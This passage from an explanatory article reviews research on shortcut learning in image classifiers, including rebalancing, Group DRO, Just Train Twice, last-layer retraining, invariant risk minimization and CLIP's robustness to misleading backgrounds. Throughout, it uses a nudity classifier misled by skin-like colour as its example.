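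On CelebA the order was reversed, with 38.3% for the hardest pictures, 58.9% for random ones and 79.0% for the easiest. Very small selections of hard examples also did badly, even though they contained the weakest spurious correlations. When Dharmasiri and colleagues took equal numbers from every group, choosing the hardest examples within each group was no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Leaving out the hardest 3% of a dataset helped in some cases where small selections failed. *Data Pruning* (2026) adds that an example's value can depend heavily on which others are present, so a single ranking is a poor guide to which examples to keep.

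### Rebalancing the groups

A developer who knows which group each image belongs to can make colour useless as a predictor by dropping images until all four groups are the same size. In the invented collection of 1,000 images, where the two small groups had 20 images each, that would leave only 80. The developer can instead keep every image and show the small groups more often during training.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these repairs with more elaborate methods, including Group DRO, which puts more weight on whichever group has the highest loss during training. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets.

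| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% |
| Equal classes, by showing the rarer class more often | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| Equal groups, by showing small groups more often | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| Equal groups, by dropping images | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% |

Dropping images was about seven times as fast as Group DRO and did about as well, although it used less than 5% of either training set. The main exception was a text dataset on which Group DRO scored 78.0% and dropping examples scored 68.9%. The misleading words appeared in only a small share of its sentences, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing threw away too much useful data to correct a mild problem. Balancing is more promising for a nudity classifier if skin-like colour misleads it on most of its training images.

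Balancing the groups by showing the small ones more often raised worst-group accuracy to a peak early in training, after which it fell. Balancing them by dropping images from the large groups gave stable results over long training. Networks can still memorise repeated images, whereas dropping images from the large groups removes the advantage of using the shortcut.

Every figure in the table, including the one for standard training, depends on group labels. Idrissi and colleagues used the labels on a separate validation set to choose the settings and when to stop training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across their four datasets fell by 10.4 percentage points for dropping images and by 15.6 for standard training. They conclude that group labels matter more for these choices than for training itself.

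In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) finds exceptions to the shortcut without group labels. After training, he alters every training image in the same way and records which predictions change. Predictions rarely change for images that follow the shortcut, which share a rule, but change far more often for the exceptions, which the network has fitted one by one. Rebalancing with the exceptions found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. The gain is large, but the result is still below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got from standard training with carefully chosen settings. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that researchers rarely compare such methods and assume different things about what the developer knows.

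### When one repair makes another shortcut worse

Balancing by colour leaves every other shortcut in place. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts of known strength. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a car in the centre, and the two shortcuts are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and another object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

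In the training pictures, the background and the extra object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The table shows the results after Li and colleagues dropped images to balance the groups. The last three columns give accuracies calculated from the gaps they published.

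| Training images balanced by | Usual mix | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Background and object | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing by background fixed the background errors but lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading object by 30 points. Balancing by object lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background by 49 points. Group DRO had a similar side effect. Balancing by both shortcuts made accuracy similar across the types of pictures, but it kept only 1% of the training images, and accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%.

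Repairs that collect a network's own mistakes can reduce one kind of error and increase another, depending on when the mistakes are collected. After one pass through the training images, a standard network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the extra object 60.6%. By the second pass, it relied less on the background and more on the object. Mistakes collected after the first pass therefore mainly expose the background shortcut. One method that trains again on such mistakes reduced background errors but increased object errors. When Li and colleagues collected the mistakes after the second pass instead, object errors fell and background errors rose.

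The researchers looked for the same problem in ImageNet, where they had discovered that networks use a watermark in Chinese characters, found on many training pictures of cartons, as a shortcut. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and made it label a goldfish as a carton. They then retrained the network's final layer on pictures repainted in other styles, as in Stylized-ImageNet. This made the network depend less on texture but more on the watermark, which now raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 percentage points instead of 30.

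This second result is much weaker. The ImageNet test set has only 50 pictures of each category, so a six-point change amounts to three carton pictures. The watermark's effect on overall accuracy hardly changed, going from a loss of 25.4 points to 25.9. The evidence for a serious Whac-A-Mole effect comes mainly from UrbanCars, whose designers made both shortcuts unusually strong.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, extends the finding with a simple model that predicts when a repair will do harm. Each feature has a strength s, and the classifier gets a group right if

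s_core + Σ s_helpful − Σ s_misleading > 0

The sums include only the shortcuts that the developer has not yet repaired. Suppose that body shape has a strength of 2, skin-like colour 2 and a bedroom setting 3. In a photograph of an empty bed with blue sheets, the missing body and missing skin colour count towards "safe" and the bedroom counts towards "nudity", so the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the classifier passes it. If the developer removes the colour shortcut, which had been hiding the error caused by the bedroom shortcut, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the classifier flags the photograph.

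In the same model, worst-group accuracy never falls when a developer repairs another shortcut. An empty bed with skin-coloured sheets, for example, rises from 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 to −1. The UrbanCars figures fit this pattern, since balancing by background doubled the accuracy on pictures where both cues mislead. A developer who tracks only worst-group accuracy could therefore miss the new errors in other groups.

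Alavi tested the prediction on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Repairing the background lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Repairing the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. This side effect was far smaller than on UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background repaired, 85.8% with the watermark repaired, and 98.2% with both repaired. Alavi used AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs and write the code, which makes independent replication more important than usual.

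### New backgrounds and generated counterexamples

Alavi repaired the bird data by pasting each bird onto a new background chosen without regard to its species. On the standard Waterbirds dataset, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 94.0%, higher than Group DRO's 86.3%. The method requires an accurate outline of every bird and knowing that the background is the problem.

An empty desert has no object to cut out, so the equivalent repair for a nudity classifier would be to change the colours in its training pictures. A developer could recolour safe pictures in skin tones and turn some of the nudes grey. The labels would stay the same, because neither edit changes whether a body is present, and colour would become a poor guide to them. These edits would not correct mistakes caused by a dune's curves, and by the Whac-A-Mole argument they might make such mistakes more common.

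Image generators can edit training pictures without outlines or a list of suspected shortcuts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) introduced one such method, CFKD, and *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) sets out its steps. A generator alters a training picture to try to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, either a person or a program, then judges whether the core feature has changed. If it hasn't, the new picture goes into the training set with the original label. For a dune, the generator might deepen the orange until the classifier flagged the picture, and the teacher would see that there was still no body. The 2025 paper reports better results than the alternatives on five datasets.

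*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) generated 3,880 pictures for $310.40, or eight cents each. Checking such pictures is harder than generating them. *DDB* (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce more examples of rare groups, such as blond men. Some of the pictures were corrupted, and the method worked better when a program removed the corrupted ones before training.

In Alavi's experiments, the results depended heavily on the quality of the edits. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.0% with exact backgrounds and 80.0% with generated ones. Across the datasets where he could verify the edits, only 14% to 43% of those that had passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. On CelebA, where gender was the misleading feature for hair colour, the generated edits did not help.

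An edit that changes the core feature but keeps the old label does more damage. In the two-shortcut bird dataset, Alavi repaired only the background and then replaced the bird in 5% of the training pictures with one of the other class. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A generator would make the equivalent mistake for a nudity classifier if it put a realistic body into a dune picture labelled safe. Goh's pictures from open_nsfw suggest this could happen, because a generator that raises a nudity score may do so by adding sexual content.

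### Limits on collecting nude pictures

Anyone can photograph and share dunes, pots and planks, so a developer can repair the safe half of a collection without handling any nudity. But weakening the colour rule also requires nudes that can't be recognised by colour, such as black-and-white photographs. The developer also needs to test the classifier on nudes, because it may flag fewer deserts only because it now flags less of everything.

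Collecting these pictures carries legal and ethical risks. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, and pornography gathered from the web may include them, along with pictures of adults who never agreed to publication. Someone has to look at the pictures to find out, and sharing the collection would spread any unlawful ones further. These risks help explain why Yahoo kept its training images private and why, as Leu and colleagues note, reliable public collections of NSFW pictures are lacking.

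Labelling is also a burden. *Improving Nudity Detection and NSFW Image Recognition* (KDnuggets, 2016), by a company building a detector, says that a large nudity dataset is expensive to make and may damage mental health, though this is a developer's impression rather than a finding from a study of annotators. The company instead labelled about 100 pictures and used them to weight the tags that an existing program had assigned. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%, but the company apparently measured it on the same pictures it had used to set the weights. A sample of 100 is also too small to measure errors on deserts or black-and-white nudes separately.

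Generated nudes avoid some of these problems, since no real person has to pose and the prompt can supply an initial label. But if all the nudes in the training data came from a generator and all the safe pictures came from cameras, a classifier could learn to separate them by traces left by the generator, just as the COVID-19 networks could separate patients by the source of their X-rays. A developer would therefore also need generated safe pictures for training and real nudes for testing.

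## Changing the training method, and what information it needs

A developer who cannot collect better pictures can change how a network learns from the existing ones. Some methods give more influence to exceptions such as deserts and black-and-white nudes. Others look for a rule that works equally well on pictures from different sources. All need information beyond the images and their labels, but they differ in how much and at what stage.

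### The Waterbirds benchmark

Researchers usually compare these methods on the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

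| Group | Training images | Share | Equivalent for a nudity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Street at night |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | Desert |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | Black-and-white nude |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Colour photograph of a nude |

In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, half of each kind of bird appear on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced them this way to get reliable figures for the rare groups, and they caution that a validation set would normally be as skewed as the training data. With the training mix, a validation set of about 1,200 pictures would include about 14 waterbirds on land instead of roughly 140. Results on Waterbirds therefore come from better tuning conditions than most developers have.

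### Group DRO

In standard training, the 56 waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2% in the average loss. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and L_g for the average loss in group g. Training only on the currently worst group makes the process unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g and change the weights gradually. After each picture from group g, the program updates

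q_g ← q_g × e^(η × loss)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to q_g. Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25, three have a loss of 0.1, and the fourth has a loss of 2. With η at 0.5, one picture from each group raises the fourth group's weight to about 0.46.

This was not enough by itself. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new images under the usual training settings and under two methods of keeping the network from memorising its training images.

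| Settings | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the images | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, both methods fit practically every training image, including the exceptions, so no group has any loss left for Group DRO to reduce. When the restrictions stop the network from memorising everything, it gets some images wrong. With standard training, those errors are concentrated in the rare groups, so the restrictions make its results worse. Group DRO limits the errors in those groups.

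Models also tend to be less accurate on new images from small groups than on the training images from those groups. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C / √n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. The best value of C they found for Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

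Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. A program could assign these labels for skin-like colour by counting pixels, much as the filters of the 1990s did. The labels may not have to be exact. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with a related property, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct labels and 37.8% for standard training. A rough measure of colour might therefore be enough for a nudity classifier, if colour is what misleads it.

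### Just Train Twice

A network's own mistakes can also point to the exceptions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use them to avoid labelling the groups in the training set:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training images it gets wrong, called the error set E.
3. Train a new network on all the images, counting each image in E λ times.

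The second network therefore minimises

λ × (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E)

Training of the first network has to stop before the network memorises the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the method worked best when the first network was trained for 40 to 60 passes through the images.

The published rates imply that the error set for Waterbirds held about 260 pictures, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But just over half of the pictures showed waterbirds on water, where relying on the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassified these because waterbirds are rare overall in the training data. When they removed this group from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of the method's benefit on Waterbirds seems to come from giving the rarer class more weight rather than from finding exceptions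 to the shortcut.

Replacing every picture in the error set with a random one from the same group hardly changed worst-group accuracy, which was 86.0% after the replacement. The second network needed the right mix of groups, but which pictures represented them made little difference.

The method still needs group labels for the validation set, which Liu and colleagues used to choose settings such as λ and the stopping point. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results were below those of standard training tuned with group labels, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. Only a few labels were necessary, but someone still has to know which property to label. With 119 labelled validation pictures, the method scored 86.9% on Waterbirds, and with half as many it scored 76.0%.

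### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network once in the standard way and then replace its final layer. They fit the new layer to a small set of pictures in which every combination of label and background is equally common, so the background no longer helps to predict the label. Izmailov and colleagues later used this kind of refit to show that networks often detect the core feature but give it too little weight.

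Kirichenko and colleagues build the balanced set from every validation picture in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. They fit a logistic regression to the network's features, with a penalty that removes features of little use. They repeat this ten times with different random selections and average the resulting weights.

They left the earlier layers alone because of an experiment with three versions of Waterbirds, which differed in the share of training birds shown on the matching background. They tested the networks on the usual pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

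| Birds on the matching background in training | Worst group, usual pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It still recognised birds almost as well as the other two networks when the background wasn't misleading. All three had started from ImageNet training, which includes many birds.

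Retraining the last layer does not always recover the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah's test with pairs of digits and photographs, and found that a new last layer could usually extract the harder feature with high accuracy. The exception was when the digit matched the label in every training picture and the core feature was much more complex, such as the difference between a car and a truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important attributes before its last layer, so they retrain on features selected from all the layers. They report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

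Fitting a last layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for more than a million images, once the network has computed their features. It also doesn't require the original training data, so anyone could try it on open_nsfw without Yahoo's images, using a few hundred pictures of deserts, other landscapes, and nudes in colour and in black and white.

### How much the methods gain

Kirichenko and colleagues compare the methods in the following table, which does not include invariant risk minimization. Their figures for Group DRO and Just Train Twice match those in the original papers. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set.

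| Method | Group labels, training set | Group labels, validation set | Waterbirds average / worst | CelebA average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (ERM) | none | none | 98.1% / 74.9% | 95.3% / 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | none | for tuning | 93.3% / 86.7% | 88.0% / 81.1% |
| Group DRO | all images | for tuning | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | none | for tuning and fitting the layer | 94.2% / 92.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% |

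Last-layer retraining does about as well as Group DRO but needs far fewer group labels. Both raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 40 percentage points.

These gains depend heavily on the version of standard training used for comparison. Sagawa and colleagues reported that standard training reached 63.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while Liu and colleagues reported 72.6% and Kirichenko and colleagues 74.9%. Idrissi and colleagues tuned it carefully and reached 85.5%. Group DRO improved on standard training by 27.7 points in Sagawa's comparison but by only 1.6 points in Idrissi's. On CelebA, the gains were 41.1 and 7.2 points, respectively. Much of the apparent progress between papers may come from more thorough tuning.

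Independent comparisons also give reason for caution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) found that well-tuned standard training was hard to beat on images from domains absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues (2023) compared how well methods handle changes in the mix of groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites both among benchmarks with mixed results, some of which found that standard training matched or beat the specialised methods.

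### When there are only eight exceptions

That study tested the methods with far less data than Waterbirds provides. Most of its training sets had 800 images, including 8 in each rare group, and its validation sets had 200, including 2 in each rare group. The researchers trained small networks from random starting weights, let them learn a shortcut, and then tried to correct each network with five methods.

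There were five classification tasks, each with its own misleading property:

- the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background
- whether a person is smiling, with the strength of a watermark
- whether a person is blond, with gender
- whether breast tissue contains cancer, with the tint that each of two hospitals gives its images
- how mature an ovarian follicle is, with its size

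Each of the first four tasks had two versions, one with two rare groups and one with a single rare group. The follicle data was naturally imbalanced and was left unchanged. This made nine tests in total.

Besides Group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tried two methods that look for the misleading property inside the network. Both compare the network's internal activations for images with and without the property, and use the difference to find a direction v that represents it. One of them, P-ClArC, replaces an image's activations a with

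a − [(a − z) · v] v

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the property. Every image then looks, in this one respect, like an image without it. The other, RR-ClArC, trains the network further with a penalty if moving along v changes its answer. The fifth method was CFKD, in which a teacher checks generated counterexamples.

The table averages the published results over the nine tests. Mean group accuracy is the plain average of the four groups' accuracies.

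| Method | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest mean group accuracy in six of the nine tests, but the comparison favours it because its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. This gave CFKD information that the other methods did not have. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped to develop CFKD. On one version of the cancer task, CFKD did not change mean group accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

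The study put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage by reusing training images so that every method had the same data. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend fitting the new layer to pictures that the network has not seen. In most tests the method had only 32 pictures to use, and the network had usually memorised all of them, so the layer had no errors to correct and hardly changed. The follicle data had 93 training images per group, which the network had not fully memorised, and there the method raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

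Tuning was unreliable for every method that used group accuracy. A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky prediction can decide which settings a developer chooses. A moderation team with only two black-and-white nudes in its validation set would have the same problem.

The study also tried to obtain the group labels automatically by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy. This failed altogether in four of the nine tests. In a fifth, SpRAy assigned 30 pictures to the group of unsmiling people with a strong watermark, but only six belonged there. For the tissue images, it detected a black bar that covered part of some pictures instead of the difference in tint. For hair colour, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. The reproducibility study got consistently accurate labels only for the squares, where the misleading property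 was very simple. Skin-like colour is also simple, but it can appear anywhere in a photograph, and SpRAy's failure to detect the tint in the tissue images suggests that this could make it hard to find.

### Invariant risk minimization

A developer who has not identified the misleading property may still know where each picture came from. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use this information to look for rules that stay the same across sources. They call each source, such as a country, a hospital or a website, an environment. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies, and a classifier should ignore it. The shape of a cow should identify it equally well in both countries.

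The method looks for features on which a single final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Checking this exactly is very difficult, so the practical version minimises

Σ R_e + λ × Σ (dR_e / dw)², with the derivative taken at w = 1

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and w is a number that multiplies all the classifier's scores. If making the scores larger or smaller would reduce the loss in one environment, the classifier is not the best one there, and the second term penalises it.

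Suppose two websites supply equal numbers of pictures, half of which show nudity. Skin-like colour matches the label in 80% of the pictures from website A and 90% of those from website B. Body shape matches the label in 85% of the pictures from each website, because some bodies are partly hidden. Across all the pictures, each feature matches the label 85% of the time.

A classifier that uses only colour would learn scores of +1.73 and −1.73, which correspond to 85% confidence. This confidence is too high for A and too low for B, so the derivative is 0.087 for A and −0.087 for B, and the penalty is 0.015 × λ. A classifier that uses only shape has the same total loss but no penalty, so it does better under this method.

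The choice of λ matters because using both features lowers the loss. If the two features make errors independently, a classifier that weights them equally beats the one based on shape unless λ is above about 165. A developer has to choose λ without knowing how much colour will mislead the classifier later.

Minimising the loss in the worst environment would not solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted average over the environments. Whatever weights the two websites are given, colour still agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the pictures, so it still helps predict the label. With the right weights, group DRO can make colour useless as a predictor, because its groups divide the pictures by colour as well as by label.

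According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theoretical guarantee for invariant risk minimization covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. Modern image classifiers are nonlinear, and a developer may have training data from only two or three sources.

### Why the data alone cannot settle the question

Now suppose that someone shuffles 8,000 pictures from the two websites and deletes the record of which came from where. The collection then looks like this:

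| Features in the picture | Labelled "nude" | Labelled "not nude" |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-like colour and body shape | 2,890 | 90 |
| Skin-like colour only | 510 | 510 |
| Body shape only | 510 | 510 |
| Neither | 90 | 2,890 |

Swapping the words "skin-like colour" and "body shape" leaves every number in the table the same. A clothes shop could have the same table for garments in the colour it calls "nude", if it usually photographs those garments on a model. For the shop, colour is the core feature and body shape is the misleading one.

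A training method that receives only these numbers must produce the same classifier in both cases, so the classifier will give the same answer for a picture with skin-like colour and no body. For the moderator, that picture is a desert and the right answer is "not nude", but for the shop, it is a beige shirt on a hanger and the right answer is "nude". The classifier's answer must therefore be wrong in one of the two cases. Collecting more pictures of the same kind would only multiply the numbers, and choosing at random would be right half the time.

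Arjovsky and colleagues argue informally against shuffling data. Shuffling makes the training and test images more alike, but it destroys the information about which patterns hold across sources. Lin and colleagues (2022) make the argument formally. Developers should therefore record the website, date and camera for each picture, since they cannot recover this information from the labels later.

Knowing the source helps only if the core feature is the stable one. If colour agreed with the label in 85% of the pictures on both websites, the two features would again be indistinguishable. If one website had many more partly hidden bodies than the other, the link with shape could vary while the link with colour stayed stable, and invariant risk minimization would then produce a classifier that relies on colour.

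A real network receives pixels rather than two columns, so it does not treat the features equally. But its preference is an extra assumption, which can be wrong. A preference for simple features would favour colour, which is useful for the shop but misleading for the moderator. Just Train Twice is based on the opposite assumption, that whatever a network learns first is misleading. In the shop, it would give more influence to garments whose colour is hard to judge, and could push the classifier towards looking for bodies. The group labels in the validation set would reveal that mistake.

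### Keeping useful context

Some context is real evidence, and removing it reduces accuracy. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining lowers average accuracy on pictures with the training mix from 98.1% to 94.2%, which means 58 errors per 1,000 pictures instead of 19. If the mix never changed, and errors on rare birds were no worse than other errors, the original network would be the better classifier.

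Kirichenko and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. They refitted a network's last layer on a mixture of ImageNet pictures and pictures in which the objects had random backgrounds. The network became better at recognising objects on unusual backgrounds and slightly worse on the original pictures, which they attribute to the background being relevant there. Reducing the use of texture can lower accuracy more. Refitting the last layer only on pictures repainted in other styles raised the share of choices made by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Including the original pictures in the refit avoided most of that loss, with 30.6% of choices made by shape and 74.5% accuracy.

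An alternative is to keep the misleading feature but correct how much it counts. If colour and shape are independent within each label, the earlier formula for the odds of nudity only needs an extra factor for shape:

odds = (base-rate odds) × (colour factor) × (shape factor)

On the seized phone, the base-rate odds were 1 to 99 and the colour factor was 24, or 9.6 with many desert photos. Suppose the shape factor is 20 for a partly covered body and 1/20 for a dune.

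| How colour counts | Partly covered body | Dune |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 17% | 0.05% |
| Factor of 9.6 | 66% | 0.5% |
| Factor of 24 | 83% | 1.2% |

At a 50% threshold, a classifier that ignored colour would miss the body, while one that used either factor would detect it without flagging the dune. Using colour is harmless here because the dune's shape is strong evidence against nudity. A network that has barely learned shape lacks that protection and could flag the dune because of its colour.

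Choosing the right colour factor requires labelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will be used, and a value that suits most phones may not suit a desert photographer's phone. Developers may also have reasons to discard a cue that predicts the label. Gender helps to predict hair colour in CelebA, but classifiers trained in the standard way misclassify more than half of the blond men. If a nudity classifier similarly used a woman's face as evidence, it could be right more often on average and still flag many more harmless pictures of women than of men.

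## Whether large pretrained models rely less on misleading patterns

The safe pictures used to train a small nudity classifier may include no deserts, but a collection of hundreds of millions of web pictures almost certainly includes many, often with captions that mention sand or dunes. A network trained on such a collection should therefore recognise a dune, and a model that can also describe a scene in words should be able to report that nobody is in it.

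### How training on captions works

CLIP, the OpenAI network on which many nudity filters are built, learned from about 400 million pictures with captions. Training takes a batch of these pairs and computes the similarity s_ij between every picture i and every caption j. For each picture, it lowers

−log [ e^(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability the network gives to the right caption, and τ controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the best-matching captions. A second term does the same for each caption, using the probability of the right image.

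Suppose a batch consists of pictures of a dune, a loaf, a clay pot and a nude, all the same colour. A network that responded only to colour could not match the captions to the pictures, so on average it would give the right caption a probability of no more than 1/4. To do better, it would have to use properties that distinguish a dune from a body. Training does not reward a classifier for using those properties if it has only two labels and its training data contains no deserts.

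But the formula rewards anything that helps to match a picture with its caption, including the background and any text in the picture. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, found that about half of the pictures in the LAION-2B collection contain visible text, and that about 30% of caption words also appear in the picture. A network can match many of these pairs by recognising the words in the picture. CLIP could also link "nude" to skin-like colours in pictures without nudity if enough captions use the word as a colour name, as the clothes shop in the earlier example did, but this is a guess.

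### CLIP's early record

CLIP became known for performing well on altered versions of the ImageNet test, where networks trained on ImageNet did much worse. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) doubt that these results show CLIP relies less on misleading patterns. Researchers had designed most of the tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, and CLIP's much larger training set may have included similar pictures.

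The advantage does seem real for misleading patterns in ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on misleading features that included 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues' search, such as the bird feeder that networks classify as a hummingbird. CLIP relied on these features less than linear classifiers did. It did much worse when a category name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained text.

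The results on Waterbirds are less impressive. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. The accuracy on land is within the range of worst-group accuracies for standard training in the studies described earlier. The paper's own model, trained on only 12 million image-text pairs, was less sensitive to the background.

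### Animals on backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Wang and colleagues wanted a test based on CLIP's weaknesses instead of ImageNet's. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one version of CLIP on the rest and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the easy group contains photographs with the background on which CLIP was most accurate, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it was least accurate. The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The version of CLIP they tested recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

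The table shows the accuracy of several networks in classifying images into all 1,000 ImageNet categories. ViT stands for vision transformer, and B and L stand for the base and large sizes.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to select the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
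| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The first row exaggerates the problem because the researchers used that network's mistakes to select the photographs. They did not use the other versions of CLIP in the selection, but those versions still lost between 9 and 24 points.

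Increasing the collection from 400 million to 2 billion pairs barely reduced the drop. Larger networks helped more, and the largest one trained on LAION-2B lost 10.6 points. Better data also helped more. DataComp-1B is half the size of LAION-2B but gave a much smaller drop for the same network. The choice of CLIP version could therefore matter a good deal for a nudity filter built on it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to these particular backgrounds. However, the comparison favours those networks, because nobody selected the photographs based on the networks' mistakes, and the networks had trained on exactly the 1,000 categories in the test. They still lost between 8 and 20 points.

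The researchers also proved, for a simplified linear version of CLIP, that training on captions does not by itself prevent shortcuts. If the background almost always matches the caption and gives a sufficiently stronger signal than the object, the model misclassifies roughly half or more of the images where the background doesn't match. In an experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each shown against one particular background colour 80% of the time. Captions that named both the object and the colour made the model no more robust than standard training did.

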